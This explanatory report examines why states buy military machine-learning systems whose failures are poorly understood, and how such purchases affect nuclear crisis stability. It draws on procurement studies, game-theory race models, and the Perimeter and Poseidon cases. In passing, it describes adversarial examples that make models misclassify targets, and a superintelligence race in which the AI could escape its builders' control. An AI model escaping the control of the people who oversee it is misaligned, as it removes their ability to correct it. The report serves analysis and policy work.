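# Why states buy risky military machine-learning systems, and what the purchases do to strategic stability

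## What are risky military machine-learning systems, and what is strategic stability?

In machine learning (ML), engineers fit a program's behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. Armed forces use it to recognise vehicles in drone footage, sort intercepted calls, propose targets and steer weapons in the last seconds of flight. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose what to strike. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that Maven had 20,000 active users in 2025 and that every American combatant command held licences by early 2026. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, names China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom among the other countries whose militaries use such tools in targeting.

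In this report, a risky system is one whose failures could be grave and are poorly understood when a state buys or fields it. Explaining why a state would still buy one requires looking at procurement, the process by which a defence ministry defines a need and then chooses, tests, buys and maintains a system. The purchase can also affect strategic stability with a nuclear-armed rival, the condition in which neither side has a strong incentive to strike first or engage in an arms race.

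### Written rules and learned behaviour

Weapons have been partly automated for decades. In the 1980s the United States fielded the Patriot and Aegis air defences, which could engage incoming missiles and aircraft on their own once an operator switched that mode on. Both ran on expert systems, which follow rules written by specialists. An engineer can read these rules and trace why the weapon fired.

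In ML, an engineer writes a training procedure and supplies examples, and the procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs fit the examples. Avin and Amadae (2019) write in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* that developers can specify and scrutinise the learning algorithm but cannot inspect the resulting behaviour as they would inspect rules. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) write in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that mathematical proofs of reliability are also hard to apply. Developers therefore have to rely on simulations and field trials, which cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

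### How learned systems fail

The most familiar failure is brittleness, the engineers' term for poor performance on data unlike a system's training data. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for recognising missiles that did well until the sensor's viewing angle changed. Its accuracy was then about 25 per cent, but its confidence score was 90 per cent, according to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The false confidence is arguably worse than the drop in accuracy, since a commander who sees a score of 90 per cent has no reason to check the result. This example rests on one officer's account of one program.

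Maven, a system already in use, was correct in roughly 60 per cent of its identifications, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeated in 2026. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 per cent. The figures are too old to describe the present version, but they illustrate why an overall average is a poor guide to performance on a particular day.

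Testing can even make brittleness worse. If engineers keep adjusting a system until it does well at one test site, they may fit it too closely to that site's conditions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon trained on data from many climates, including the tropics, but tested only in temperate Europe. It might then do badly in the tropics. This prediction is based on how civilian models are known to behave.

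An enemy can also cause failures on purpose. An adversarial example is an input crafted to make a model reliably give the wrong answer, such as a pattern that makes it misread an object in a picture. Avin and Amadae wrote in 2019 that years of research had produced no robust defence. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025) still described ML systems as particularly susceptible to these attacks. Because an enemy looks for a system's weak spots, the error rate in peacetime trials is not an upper limit on the error rate in war.

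Opacity makes these failures harder to fix. When engineers cannot explain how a system turns inputs into outputs, they struggle to find the cause of a failure, and so to tell whether a fix has removed it.

Change over time is another source of risk. Some suppliers sell what Goussac and Boulanin call "AI as a service", with continuous updates through the cloud, so the version in the field may no longer be the version that passed the test. Without updates, performance decays as conditions diverge from the training data, a problem engineers call drift. In Ukraine, an advantage from new software can vanish within months as the other side adapts.

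Data on real war are scarce, too. The maker of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertises training on more than 800,000 image frames. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) calculate that this equals 3.7 to 9.25 hours of footage at ordinary film and computer frame rates. Running time is a crude measure, because carefully chosen stills can hold far more variety than continuous video, and Wood and colleagues grant that the frames were probably well chosen. A buyer would still want to know how many of them show smoke, mud, decoys and damaged vehicles. There are no wartime recordings of a nuclear missile attack to learn from, only tests, exercises and simulations.

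### Why the risk depends on the use

Wood and colleagues argue that "military AI" is too broad a category to criticise or regulate, because each kind of system has its own problems. The table groups the main uses by function, and most of the examples come from their survey and from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco.

| Function | Example | What a wrong output could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Software that translates and summarises intercepted Russian speech | Analysts treat a harmless local idiom as a threat |
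| Image recognition | Detection of vehicles in satellite or drone pictures | A civilian lorry enters the records as a military one |
| Logistics | A proposed tool to forecast which artillery units will run short of shells | Ammunition reaches the wrong unit |
| Autonomous weapons | Drones that finish an attack after jamming cuts the radio link | The weapon hits the wrong object before anyone can intervene |
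| Planning and decision support | Software that suggests targets or drafts courses of action | A commander approves a flawed plan |
| Early warning | Software that separates missile launches from other signals | Leaders face a false alarm with minutes to decide |

One model can appear in several rows. Suppose a recogniser mislabels one vehicle in ten. It may still be a great help to an analyst sorting an archive of photographs, but it could kill people if it were connected to a weapon. Wood and colleagues observe that an intelligence tool and a targeting tool may make identical mistakes, and that how serious those mistakes are depends on what people do with the output. "Risky" therefore describes a system in a particular use, and a ministry that has judged a technique safe in one use has learned rather little about whether it is safe in another.

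How easily people can check the output also varies. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey argued that operators doing narrow tasks still have a fair idea of what the answer should look like and can question the machine's output. Errors in planning are harder to catch. Breaking Defense (2025) reported on a US Air Force experiment called DASH, in which software produced plans much faster than human staff did, but some of the plans contained subtle errors, such as a failure to choose the right sensor for the weather. Catching that kind of mistake requires an expert to check the plan, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this less likely to happen.

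The fault may also lie outside the model, where a buyer who examines only the model will miss it. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. An American investigation found the United States responsible, according to press reports cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), and critics of the wider campaign blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* (2026), drawing on the Los Angeles Times, points to a target database years overdue for replacement and an overlooked note that the building was a school. Some targeting experts hope that more automation, such as a cross-check against public maps, would catch such errors.

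### The phases of a military purchase

Countries buy in different ways, but Goussac and Boulanin find six phases common to most purchases. A purchase might begin with a ministry that wants software to pick out tanks in drone video.

1. **Assessing the need.** Officials ask what the force lacks. They can also ask whether more analysts or a conventional sensor would do the job. If they skip this, the later phases test how well a product works and never whether to have it.
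2. **Specifying requirements.** "Accurate" is not a requirement that a supplier can fail. "Misses fewer than one tank in twenty, at dusk, in snow, under netting" is. Conditions that nobody writes down here will probably go untested, and safeguards are difficult to add later.
3. **Finding suppliers and inviting bids.** Hype about AI can hide what a product does, and officials without technical training may not know what to ask.
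4. **Evaluating, negotiating and selecting.** The ministry needs its own experts, or a trusted third party, to test the supplier's claims. Without them it is choosing between brochures.
5. **Managing the contract and delivery.** The contract settles what the supplier must prove and who answers for failures. It can also give the ministry a right to retest every update. Acceptance tests belong here, and their methods come from aircraft and missiles, whose behaviour engineers can measure and reproduce.
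6. **Reviewing.** For learned software the review has to continue through years of maintenance, because drift and updates can undo an earlier pass.

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to review whether a new weapon could be used lawfully. The protocol does not define "new", so it is unclear when a retrained model needs another review.

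The phases are meant to run in order, but with ML they tend to overlap and repeat, as the force fields an early version, learns from it and asks for a better one. That gives more occasions to discover a failure, but fewer fixed points at which someone has to approve or reject the system. Goussac and Boulanin write that ministries now under pressure to buy faster must either wait until a system meets the established standard of assurance or change the standard. Their analysis, based on documents, interviews and a closed workshop, identifies where risk could come to light but does not count how often it does.

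### Strategic stability

American strategists developed the idea of strategic stability in the 1950s and early 1960s, when both superpowers feared a surprise attack on their nuclear forces. Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability* (2024), gives its two usual conditions: neither side has an incentive to launch a nuclear first strike in a crisis (crisis stability) or to expand its nuclear arms (arms race stability).

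The reasoning behind crisis stability goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who saw that the fear of being attacked first can be a reason to attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would lose 100 if its rival struck first, 60 if it struck first and destroyed much of the rival's arsenal, and nothing if neither struck. If the state puts the chance of an imminent attack at *p*, waiting has an expected loss of 100 × *p*, so striking first looks better once *p* exceeds 0.6. The rival is making the same calculation, and because each side knows this, each raises its own estimate of *p*.

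Suppose both sides now put their missiles on submarines that no first strike can find. Striking first barely reduces the retaliation, so the loss from doing it rises to, say, 98, and *p* would have to exceed 0.98. The submarines provide a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. When both sides have one, their arsenals are safe but their societies can still be destroyed, which strategists call mutual vulnerability. Cold War analysts concluded from this that inaccurate missiles, good only for hitting cities, helped stability, while missile defences and missiles accurate enough to destroy other missiles harmed it, a conclusion that newcomers often find perverse.

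Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, argues that crisis instability and arms racing both arise from a state's fear that its forces would not survive an attack, and differ in how quickly the state acts on that fear. It can fire its weapons within minutes or raise their alert level within hours, as China did in October 1969 when its defence minister expected a Soviet nuclear attack. It can move existing weapons within months. Acton suggests that Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that Washington had studied a first strike. Over years, the state can build new weapons, so procurement is among the slowest responses. Motives in such cases are hard to prove, and Acton admits that the available information is not enough to separate strategic from bureaucratic reasons for China's build-up. Acton's account also covers non-nuclear weapons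 that could destroy nuclear forces or the means of operating them, so an ML system could affect stability without being used in nuclear weapons.

Governments disagree about what "strategic stability" means. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union defined it as the absence of incentives for a first nuclear strike, as the Carnegie Endowment (2019) recounts. Russian officials have since extended it to conventional imbalances, and some Chinese scholars doubt that it applies to two unequal powers. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) calls the two-part definition one of the narrowest. That narrowness helps in judging a purchase, because peace in general depends on much besides weapons.

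Critics of the narrow sense, such as Albert Wohlstetter, objected that states rarely attack merely because they misread a rival as about to attack. Acton replies that nobody claimed otherwise, but that such a misreading is one way a nuclear war could start and is worth preventing. A harder problem for the narrow sense is the stability-instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in 1965. If both sides are sure that nuclear war would be suicidal, they may feel freer to fight a conventional one.

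All of this assumes that leaders can detect an attack and order a response. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures they use to warn, command and control nuclear forces. Parts of it also serve conventional war. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, so an enemy who blinds one to win a conventional battle may appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.

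### Three kinds of escalation

RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because the threshold depends on a participant's perception, the other side may not know where it is.

- **Deliberate escalation** is intended: Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to strangle the British economy.
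- **Inadvertent escalation** follows from a deliberate act whose effect on the rival was not foreseen: in 1995 NATO planners chose cruise missiles for a target in Bosnia on purely practical grounds, and Serb leaders took them for a major step up in the war.
- **Accidental escalation** comes from a mistake, a malfunction or an unauthorised act: a faulty early-warning system reports an attack that is not happening, and forces respond.

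Real cases can blur the last two. HCSS's *Preventing the Unthinkable* (2022), from a Dutch security institute, describes three ways Russia and the West might escalate unintentionally, one of which is a Russian attack ordered deliberately but based on false intelligence. An ML error could easily lead to this kind of escalation if software mislabelled a launch or a convoy and a person acted on the label. Such escalation counts as accidental here because a mistake causes it.

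Analysts disagree about how much weight to give these dangers. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, points out that few wars have begun inadvertently, without policymakers' authorisation. This is a fair reason for caution about the more alarming scenarios. But it concerns only how wars start, and misreadings can also happen during a war, as when NATO's choice of missile was misread while it was fighting in Bosnia.

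## Why would a state buy a system that it knows to be risky?

A ministry may know that a system needs two more years of trials but buy it now because it fears meeting a rival that did not wait. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how this fear leads two careful states to an outcome that neither wants. Its mathematical models show what would follow if buyers reasoned in a certain way. The best-known cases, a Soviet launch system and a Russian torpedo, provide only partial evidence on whether real buyers reason this way.

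### A game with two buyers

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose between fielding a tested system and an untested one. All the numbers here are invented. If only one state fields an untested system, it gains 5 because it has the new capability sooner, and its rival loses 5. If both do, the advantages cancel. Each untested system also adds a probability *p* of an accident, such as a mistaken strike that starts a war, in which each state loses 100. One untested system therefore gives each state an expected loss of 100 × *p*, which is 2 when *p* is 2 per cent.

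| | B fields a tested system | B fields an untested system |
|---|---|---|
| **A fields a tested system** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −7, B: +3 |
| **A fields an untested system** | A: +3, B: −7 | A: −4, B: −4 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by buying the untested system and 0 by holding back too. If B buys, A gets −4 by buying and −7 by holding back. Buying is better by 3 in either case. B reasons the same way, so both buy and get −4 each, although both would have got 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both states know the risk exactly when they buy, so the outcome is not the result of misjudgment.

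More generally, buying changes a state's own result by 5 − 100 × *p*, whatever the rival does. Both states therefore buy when *p* is below 5 per cent and wait when it is above. As a result, risks just below 5 per cent do the most harm. Each state's result falls to almost −10 as *p* approaches 5 per cent, then returns to 0 once both wait. Both states buy at these harmful risks because each counts the 100 × *p* that it expects to lose from its own purchase but ignores the equal loss that it inflicts on its rival.

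Buyers can also be wrong about *p*. If both believe it is 2 per cent when it is really 8 per cent, they buy for the same reason as before and end at −16 each. Had they known the true figure, both would have kept to tested systems, because even buying alone would have left a state at −3. Better testing could have prevented this loss. If *p* really is 2 per cent, better testing would not help, and only a change in the payoffs, for example through an agreement that each side can check, would make restraint worthwhile.

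Mistakes of this size are easy to make. A system with an 8 per cent chance of failing in each exercise would still get through ten exercises without a failure about 43 per cent of the time. Horowitz (2026), a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, adds a psychological reason in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. People often overestimate a new technology at first. Disappointment may then make them trust it too little, until experience corrects their expectations. Horowitz expects the greatest danger when enthusiasm is high enough for a military to field an algorithm that still has serious safety problems. The pattern is a conceptual sketch, and Horowitz notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of hype.

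### When each side copies the other

So far, the loss from falling behind has equalled the gain from getting ahead. Many governments, though, fear falling behind far more than they want to get ahead. Suppose the loss from falling behind is 20 instead of 5, and *p* is 8 per cent. If the rival holds back, a state does best to hold back too, which gives it 0 rather than the −3 it would get by buying. If the rival buys, the state does best to buy, which gives it −16 rather than the −28 it would get by holding back. Each state now wants to do whatever the other does, so the pair can settle on both holding back, with 0 each, or both buying, with −16 each.

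Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task, would be a trust dilemma. The usual argument for racing is that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, but a technology that powerful could also provoke a war before it was finished, or escape its builders' control. Informed states would therefore prefer mutual restraint, and would race only if they expected others to. Almost no military purchase offers so large an advantage or carries so much risk, so the argument does not apply directly to them.

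With the numbers above, a state should buy once it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that its rival will, so the decision can depend heavily on a guess about the rival. Governments have guessed badly before. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes how Americans in the 1950s believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, neither of which existed. The quality of a rival's software is much harder to estimate than the number of its bombers or missiles.

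### Choosing how much safety to give up

In practice, buyers can usually choose how much safety to give up. They can drop one trial, shorten another or accept a weaker safeguard. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitors making this kind of choice. The model was designed for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but the paper suggests that it also fits other technology races in which coming first brings a large advantage.

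Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit μ. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

A team receives 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's project succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The upper limit μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, the teams are close in capability and the one that takes the most risk wins.

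The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than seeing a rival win, so the expected gain is ε × *s* × *e*/μ.
- It also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, at an expected cost of ε/*n*.

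The teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting further equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*), or at complete safety if μ is at least *e* × *n*. More enmity or more rivals means less safety. With two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and μ at 1.5, the safety level is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. Adding a third, equally hostile team raises that chance to 50 per cent.

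Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The values in the table come from their formulas, with μ still at 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if no team knows any capability | Disaster if each team knows only its own | Disaster if every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
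| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how close their rivals are. A team that knows a rival is close behind also knows that a small cut in precautions could decide the race. Without that knowledge, a team has to weigh the small chance that a cut will change the outcome against the danger it will certainly face if it wins.

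The result has exceptions. When enmity is lower, it can be safer for everyone to know every team's capability than for each team to know only its own, as the rows for 0.5 show. Extra rivals can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to come first in a large field. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five.

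The finding about information is uncomfortable for armed forces, which spend heavily on finding out what their rivals can do, but it concerns only information about competitors' capabilities. The teams in the model already know exactly how much danger each cut in safety brings, whereas the buyers in the two-state game fared badly because they did not. A ministry can therefore gain from learning how its own system fails, even if news of a rival's progress would only make it hurry.

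### How a purchase differs from a race

Unlike the race in this model, military competition seldom gives the winner everything, because the second-best force can still fight and deter. Britain launched 29 capital ships between 1908 and 1912 and Germany 17, yet the German fleet fought the Royal Navy to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. AI Frontiers, which gives these figures, warns that leaders may equate falling behind in AI with total defeat. If they do, they may cut corners to stay ahead, even if coming second would not mean defeat.

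States also make these purchases repeatedly, with every budget, which should favour restraint. Suppose that A and B play the 2 per cent game repeatedly, and that each holds back until the other cheats and then never holds back again. A state that cheats gains 3 once and then loses 4 in every later round. Cheating is not worthwhile if a state values each round at least 43 per cent as much as the one before it, which is not a demanding condition for a government that expects to last. But states can punish cheating only if they can detect it. Horowitz points out that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is. Satellite images would not reveal a skipped test either.

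The least realistic assumption is that an accident hurts both sides. Most military accidents harm the buyer. Early in the 2003 Iraq War, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final decision, but they trusted incorrect signals from automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*). Four years later, a software fault cut off navigation and some communications in eight F-22 fighters as they crossed the international date line, again without harming an enemy.

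This does not change either state's decision in the two-state game if the buyer still loses 100 in an accident. Each buyer was already counting only its own losses, so the threshold remains 5 per cent. Both still buy at 2 per cent, but they end at −2 each instead of −4. The size of the loss matters more, and accidents of this kind are usually smaller. If the buyer loses only 10, buying is worthwhile until *p* reaches 50 per cent, and a state at war might knowingly accept a drone that often fails. If an accident could start a nuclear war and the buyer would lose 1,000, the threshold drops to half of one per cent.

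By this reasoning, states should take risks with cheap drones and be extremely cautious with nuclear forces. It is harder to explain why a state would accept risky automation in its nuclear forces, where an accident would do the most harm.

### Fear for the second strike

Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019 that the answer depends on how secure a state feels without the automation. A state that is sure of its second-strike capability has little to gain from a faster system that might go wrong, because its surviving forces will retaliate even if it misses the first minutes of an attack. A state that fears losing its arsenal or its leaders in those minutes has much more to gain. It may automate its early warning, keep uncrewed nuclear-armed aircraft on long patrols, or let machines take over some steps towards a launch. In the two-state game, a buyer who values the advantage at 20 instead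 of 5 will accept an accident risk of up to 20 per cent.

The same difference affects which errors a state tries hardest to avoid. American officials worry first about a false alarm, while Chinese officials, according to Horowitz and colleagues, worry more that their sensors will miss a real attack. China is investing heavily in AI decision support partly for that reason. The political scientist Scott Sagan described the underlying conflict as the "always-never dilemma", in which nuclear forces must always be ready to fire on command but never fire without it. No organisation can fully achieve both, and an insecure state has more reason to favour "always".

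In 2026 Horowitz extended the argument to current AI, arguing that nuclear-armed states are less likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways the more confidence they have in their second-strike forces. Russia has a reason to take risks because it sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional war and so relies more on nuclear weapons. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may also be tempted. Autocrats have another motive because they often distrust their own soldiers, and automation would leave fewer people who could disobey an order to launch.

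AI Frontiers draws the opposite conclusion about autocrats, who are reluctant to hand large decisions to anyone or anything else. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the power to order a nuclear launch. The two arguments concern different parts of the system. A leader could keep the decision to launch and automate everything after it, which would remove officers who might disobey without letting a machine decide whether to go to war. That purchase would be easier to justify, but if a false warning deceived the leader, fewer people could stop the launch.

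### Perimeter

The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if an American first strike killed its leaders. It predates modern machine learning, so it is evidence about a state's tolerance for automation and not about ML itself. Accounts vary, but Horowitz and colleagues give the main steps, largely from interviews with former Soviet officers:

1. Commanders would activate the system in a crisis.
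2. Light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. After detecting one, the system would check for communications with the General Staff.
4. If no order to halt came within a set time, from about fifteen minutes to an hour, launch authority would pass to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. The officers could then launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

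Some former officials said the system never entered service. Others said it was active but left unclear how much of it was automatic.

The motive for Perimeter fits the theory well, since its designers feared that the Soviet Union would lose its ability to retaliate. The system is a less convincing example of recklessness, because a person still had to make the final decision, although the procedure bypassed the normal chain of command. Moscow also kept Perimeter secret, which would have been foolish if it had wanted to frighten Washington. Former Soviet officers said the system was meant to influence their own leaders. If retaliation was certain, those leaders could wait out an ambiguous warning and did not have to "use or lose" their missiles. On this account, they accepted the risk of a machine passing launch authority to junior officers in order to reduce the risk of a hasty launch.

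The United States complicates the comparison because it also automated its nuclear forces, although the theory counts it as a confident state. From 1968 it had an automated network that could deliver launch orders to its forces even after an attack had destroyed the command centres. A person had to start the American transmission, whereas Perimeter could transfer authority after everyone entitled to give the order was dead. This difference is consistent with greater Soviet fear, but it is one of degree.

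### Poseidon

Poseidon is a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed Russian torpedo, 24 metres long, meant to cross an ocean without a crew and strike the far coast. When Vladimir Putin confirmed its existence in March 2018, he described it as a response to American missile defences. *V Belem morju izplula »podmornica sodnega dne«, nosi lahko več jedrskih konic*, a report in the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice, traces the idea to the 1950s. Soviet engineers gave it up because they could not fit a reactor into so small a space, and Russia revived it in the early 2000s out of fear of American missile shields. The first submarine designed for the weapon, the *Khabarovsk*, left port for sea trials on 17 August 2026, according to *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026).

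Here too, Russia's stated motive is fear of losing its second-strike capability, but the weapon would relieve that fear only slightly. As Horowitz and colleagues observe, a torpedo cannot reach command centres, missile fields or cities far inland, so Russia would still depend on the missiles that it believes American defences might stop.

In exchange, Russia would take on new risks. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, Poseidon would need about 41 hours to travel from the Denmark Strait to New York. If Russia could not recall it, diplomats might be trying to end a war while a nuclear strike was already on its way. A recall order would have to reach Poseidon under water, where radio works poorly, and an enemy might use the link to break into the system. A state that felt secure would probably not think the benefits worth these risks.

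Yet Russia has not rushed to field Poseidon. Work on the *Khabarovsk* began in 2014, and the navy had expected to receive it in 2020. Nilsen notes that the reasons for the delay are not public, so it could reflect caution, technical trouble or lack of money. It is also unclear whether the torpedo depends on ML. One Russian source suggested that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces, while the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expects its route planning to be simple, because simple methods are reliable. Poseidon is good evidence that an anxious state will accept an uncrewed nuclear weapon, but not that it will buy software whose failures it does not understand.

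Neither case is an independent test, because Horowitz and colleagues used both to develop the argument. Leaders' confidence is also hard to measure, and it is circular to infer fear from a purchase and then use that fear to explain the purchase. North Korea and Pakistan would make better tests if researchers could establish how secure their leaders feel before learning what they buy. Horowitz accepts that the evidence is still lacking. The contrast between Russian and American bombers gives the theory a little more support. In 2012 a Russian air force general said Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. In 2016 the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, particularly for nuclear missions.

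### Buying risk to make a threat believable

An aggressive state might also want automation because, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop*, handing the launch to a machine can make a nuclear threat more credible. Carrying out such a threat against a nuclear-armed rival could be suicidal, so the rival may doubt that any leader would do it. A computer would not hesitate unless it was programmed to. In the two-state game the chance of disaster is only a drawback, but a state engaged in nuclear blackmail wants the system partly because its rival fears disaster.

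Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on 800 British adults. The participants read a story set in 2030 in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. Some read that Putin would make the final decision, others that a computer would. Those who read about the computer rated Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points more likely. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11 per cent of the others. Schwartz and Horowitz then repeated the experiment with milder wording on about 1,060 members of the public and 117 members of Parliament. They call the evidence for an advantage from automation somewhat inconsistent across the three studies.

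These experiments show how the target of a threat might react to a hypothetical scenario, but not that a government would buy such a system. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the machine was on, which a real government would struggle to prove about software. Horowitz and colleagues compare the problem to a game of chicken in which a driver tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window, so the opponent does not know that the driver has lost control. Poseidon may serve a similar purpose without any automated launch. The military analyst William Alberque, cited by Slovenske novice, regards it as a weapon designed for retaliation that Putin uses in practice to pressure the West.

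### Is there an AI arms race?

In every argument so far, states buy because of one another. Armed forces may also be adopting AI for a more ordinary reason, the same one that led them to adopt computers, which is that it saves money, time and staff. According to AI Frontiers, more than 90 per cent of military jobs are in support work such as medicine and logistics, and so are most military uses of AI. A study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces found none that concerned nuclear decisions. Gradual adoption also makes it less dangerous to be late. Katzke and Futerman, who take the danger of a superintelligence race very seriously, think that if AI spread through economies as industrial technology did, the states behind the leader could probably keep rough military parity.

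Asking what a state would do if its rival stopped buying helps separate the two explanations. An army that uses software to manage its spare parts would carry on, because the savings do not depend on the enemy, whereas an army that fields a half-tested drone because the enemy has one could wait.

People who see an AI race can cite leaders' statements. President Trump's second-term National Security Strategy says AI "will decide the future". Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and China's latest five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to gain the lead. AI Frontiers, although it emphasizes support work, also concludes that the AI race is more intense than earlier arms races. But these statements concern leadership in AI as a whole, including civilian industry. They show that leaders believe they are competing, but don't establish that any ministry cancelled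 a trial as a result.

The figures on support jobs are limited evidence, because the purchases that matter most for strategic stability could all fall within the remaining tenth. Probably most military adoption of AI is as routine as the comparison with computers suggests, and rivalry most strongly affects a small number of weapons, warning and command systems. Failures of those systems would also be the most serious.

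Another objection is that commanders dislike weapons they cannot rely on. "Militaries want their systems to work," Horowitz writes, and the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems is a major obstacle to its adoption in the American armed forces. Such caution can be excessive. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature, and their army probably fought worse as a result. A state whose officers think like this may hold back even when buying is the better choice in the two-state game.

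This caution works best against faults that commanders can see. It did not protect the Patriot crews, who trusted their system because it had seemed to work. ML makes the problem worse, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, as the US Air Force's experimental missile-recognition program did. Commanders who refuse to accept an 8 per cent risk will still approve a system that carries one if trials persuade them that the risk is 2 per cent. Officials, legislators and suppliers also influence the decision, and each can benefit from an early purchase that leaves the state as a whole worse off.

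## What inside defence ministries and industry favours buying too early?

Even a state without rivals could buy a risky system too early, because the officials who decide to field it have often moved on by the time it fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fielding new targeting software this year is worth 10 to the state. The software has a 20 per cent chance of a failure that would lose the state 100, and another year of trials would remove the fault. The expected loss from fielding it now is 20, so the state should wait. But the official gets credit for the 10 at once and has perhaps a one-in-four chance of still being in the job when the failure comes, so the official's own expected loss is only 5 and fielding looks sensible.

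The official in this example knows how likely a failure is, but in most real purchases the supplier has a much better idea of that than the ministry does.

### What the seller knows

A supplier has seen the training data, the failed trials and the versions that its engineers abandoned, while the ministry may have seen little more than a demonstration. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to show how this difference in knowledge can drive out good products. Suppose two companies offer software that recognises tanks equally well in a demonstration, but one of them has spent an extra $3 million on finding and fixing faults. A ministry that cannot see the difference will choose the cheaper product. The company that did the extra work loses the contract and has less reason to do that work next time.

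Testing can narrow the gap, but Goussac and Boulanin point out that commercial secrecy can get in the way. A ministry also needs staff who can judge the results, and the Pentagon is short of them even in its Responsible AI Division. The division had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, according to findings by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, reported in The Vanguard USA's *GAO: Pentagon Responsible AI office filled 3 of 10 jobs* (2026). Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The whole department lost 78,000 civilian employees in 2025, more than a tenth of the total, according to Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026), though no published figure shows how many of them could have judged an AI product.

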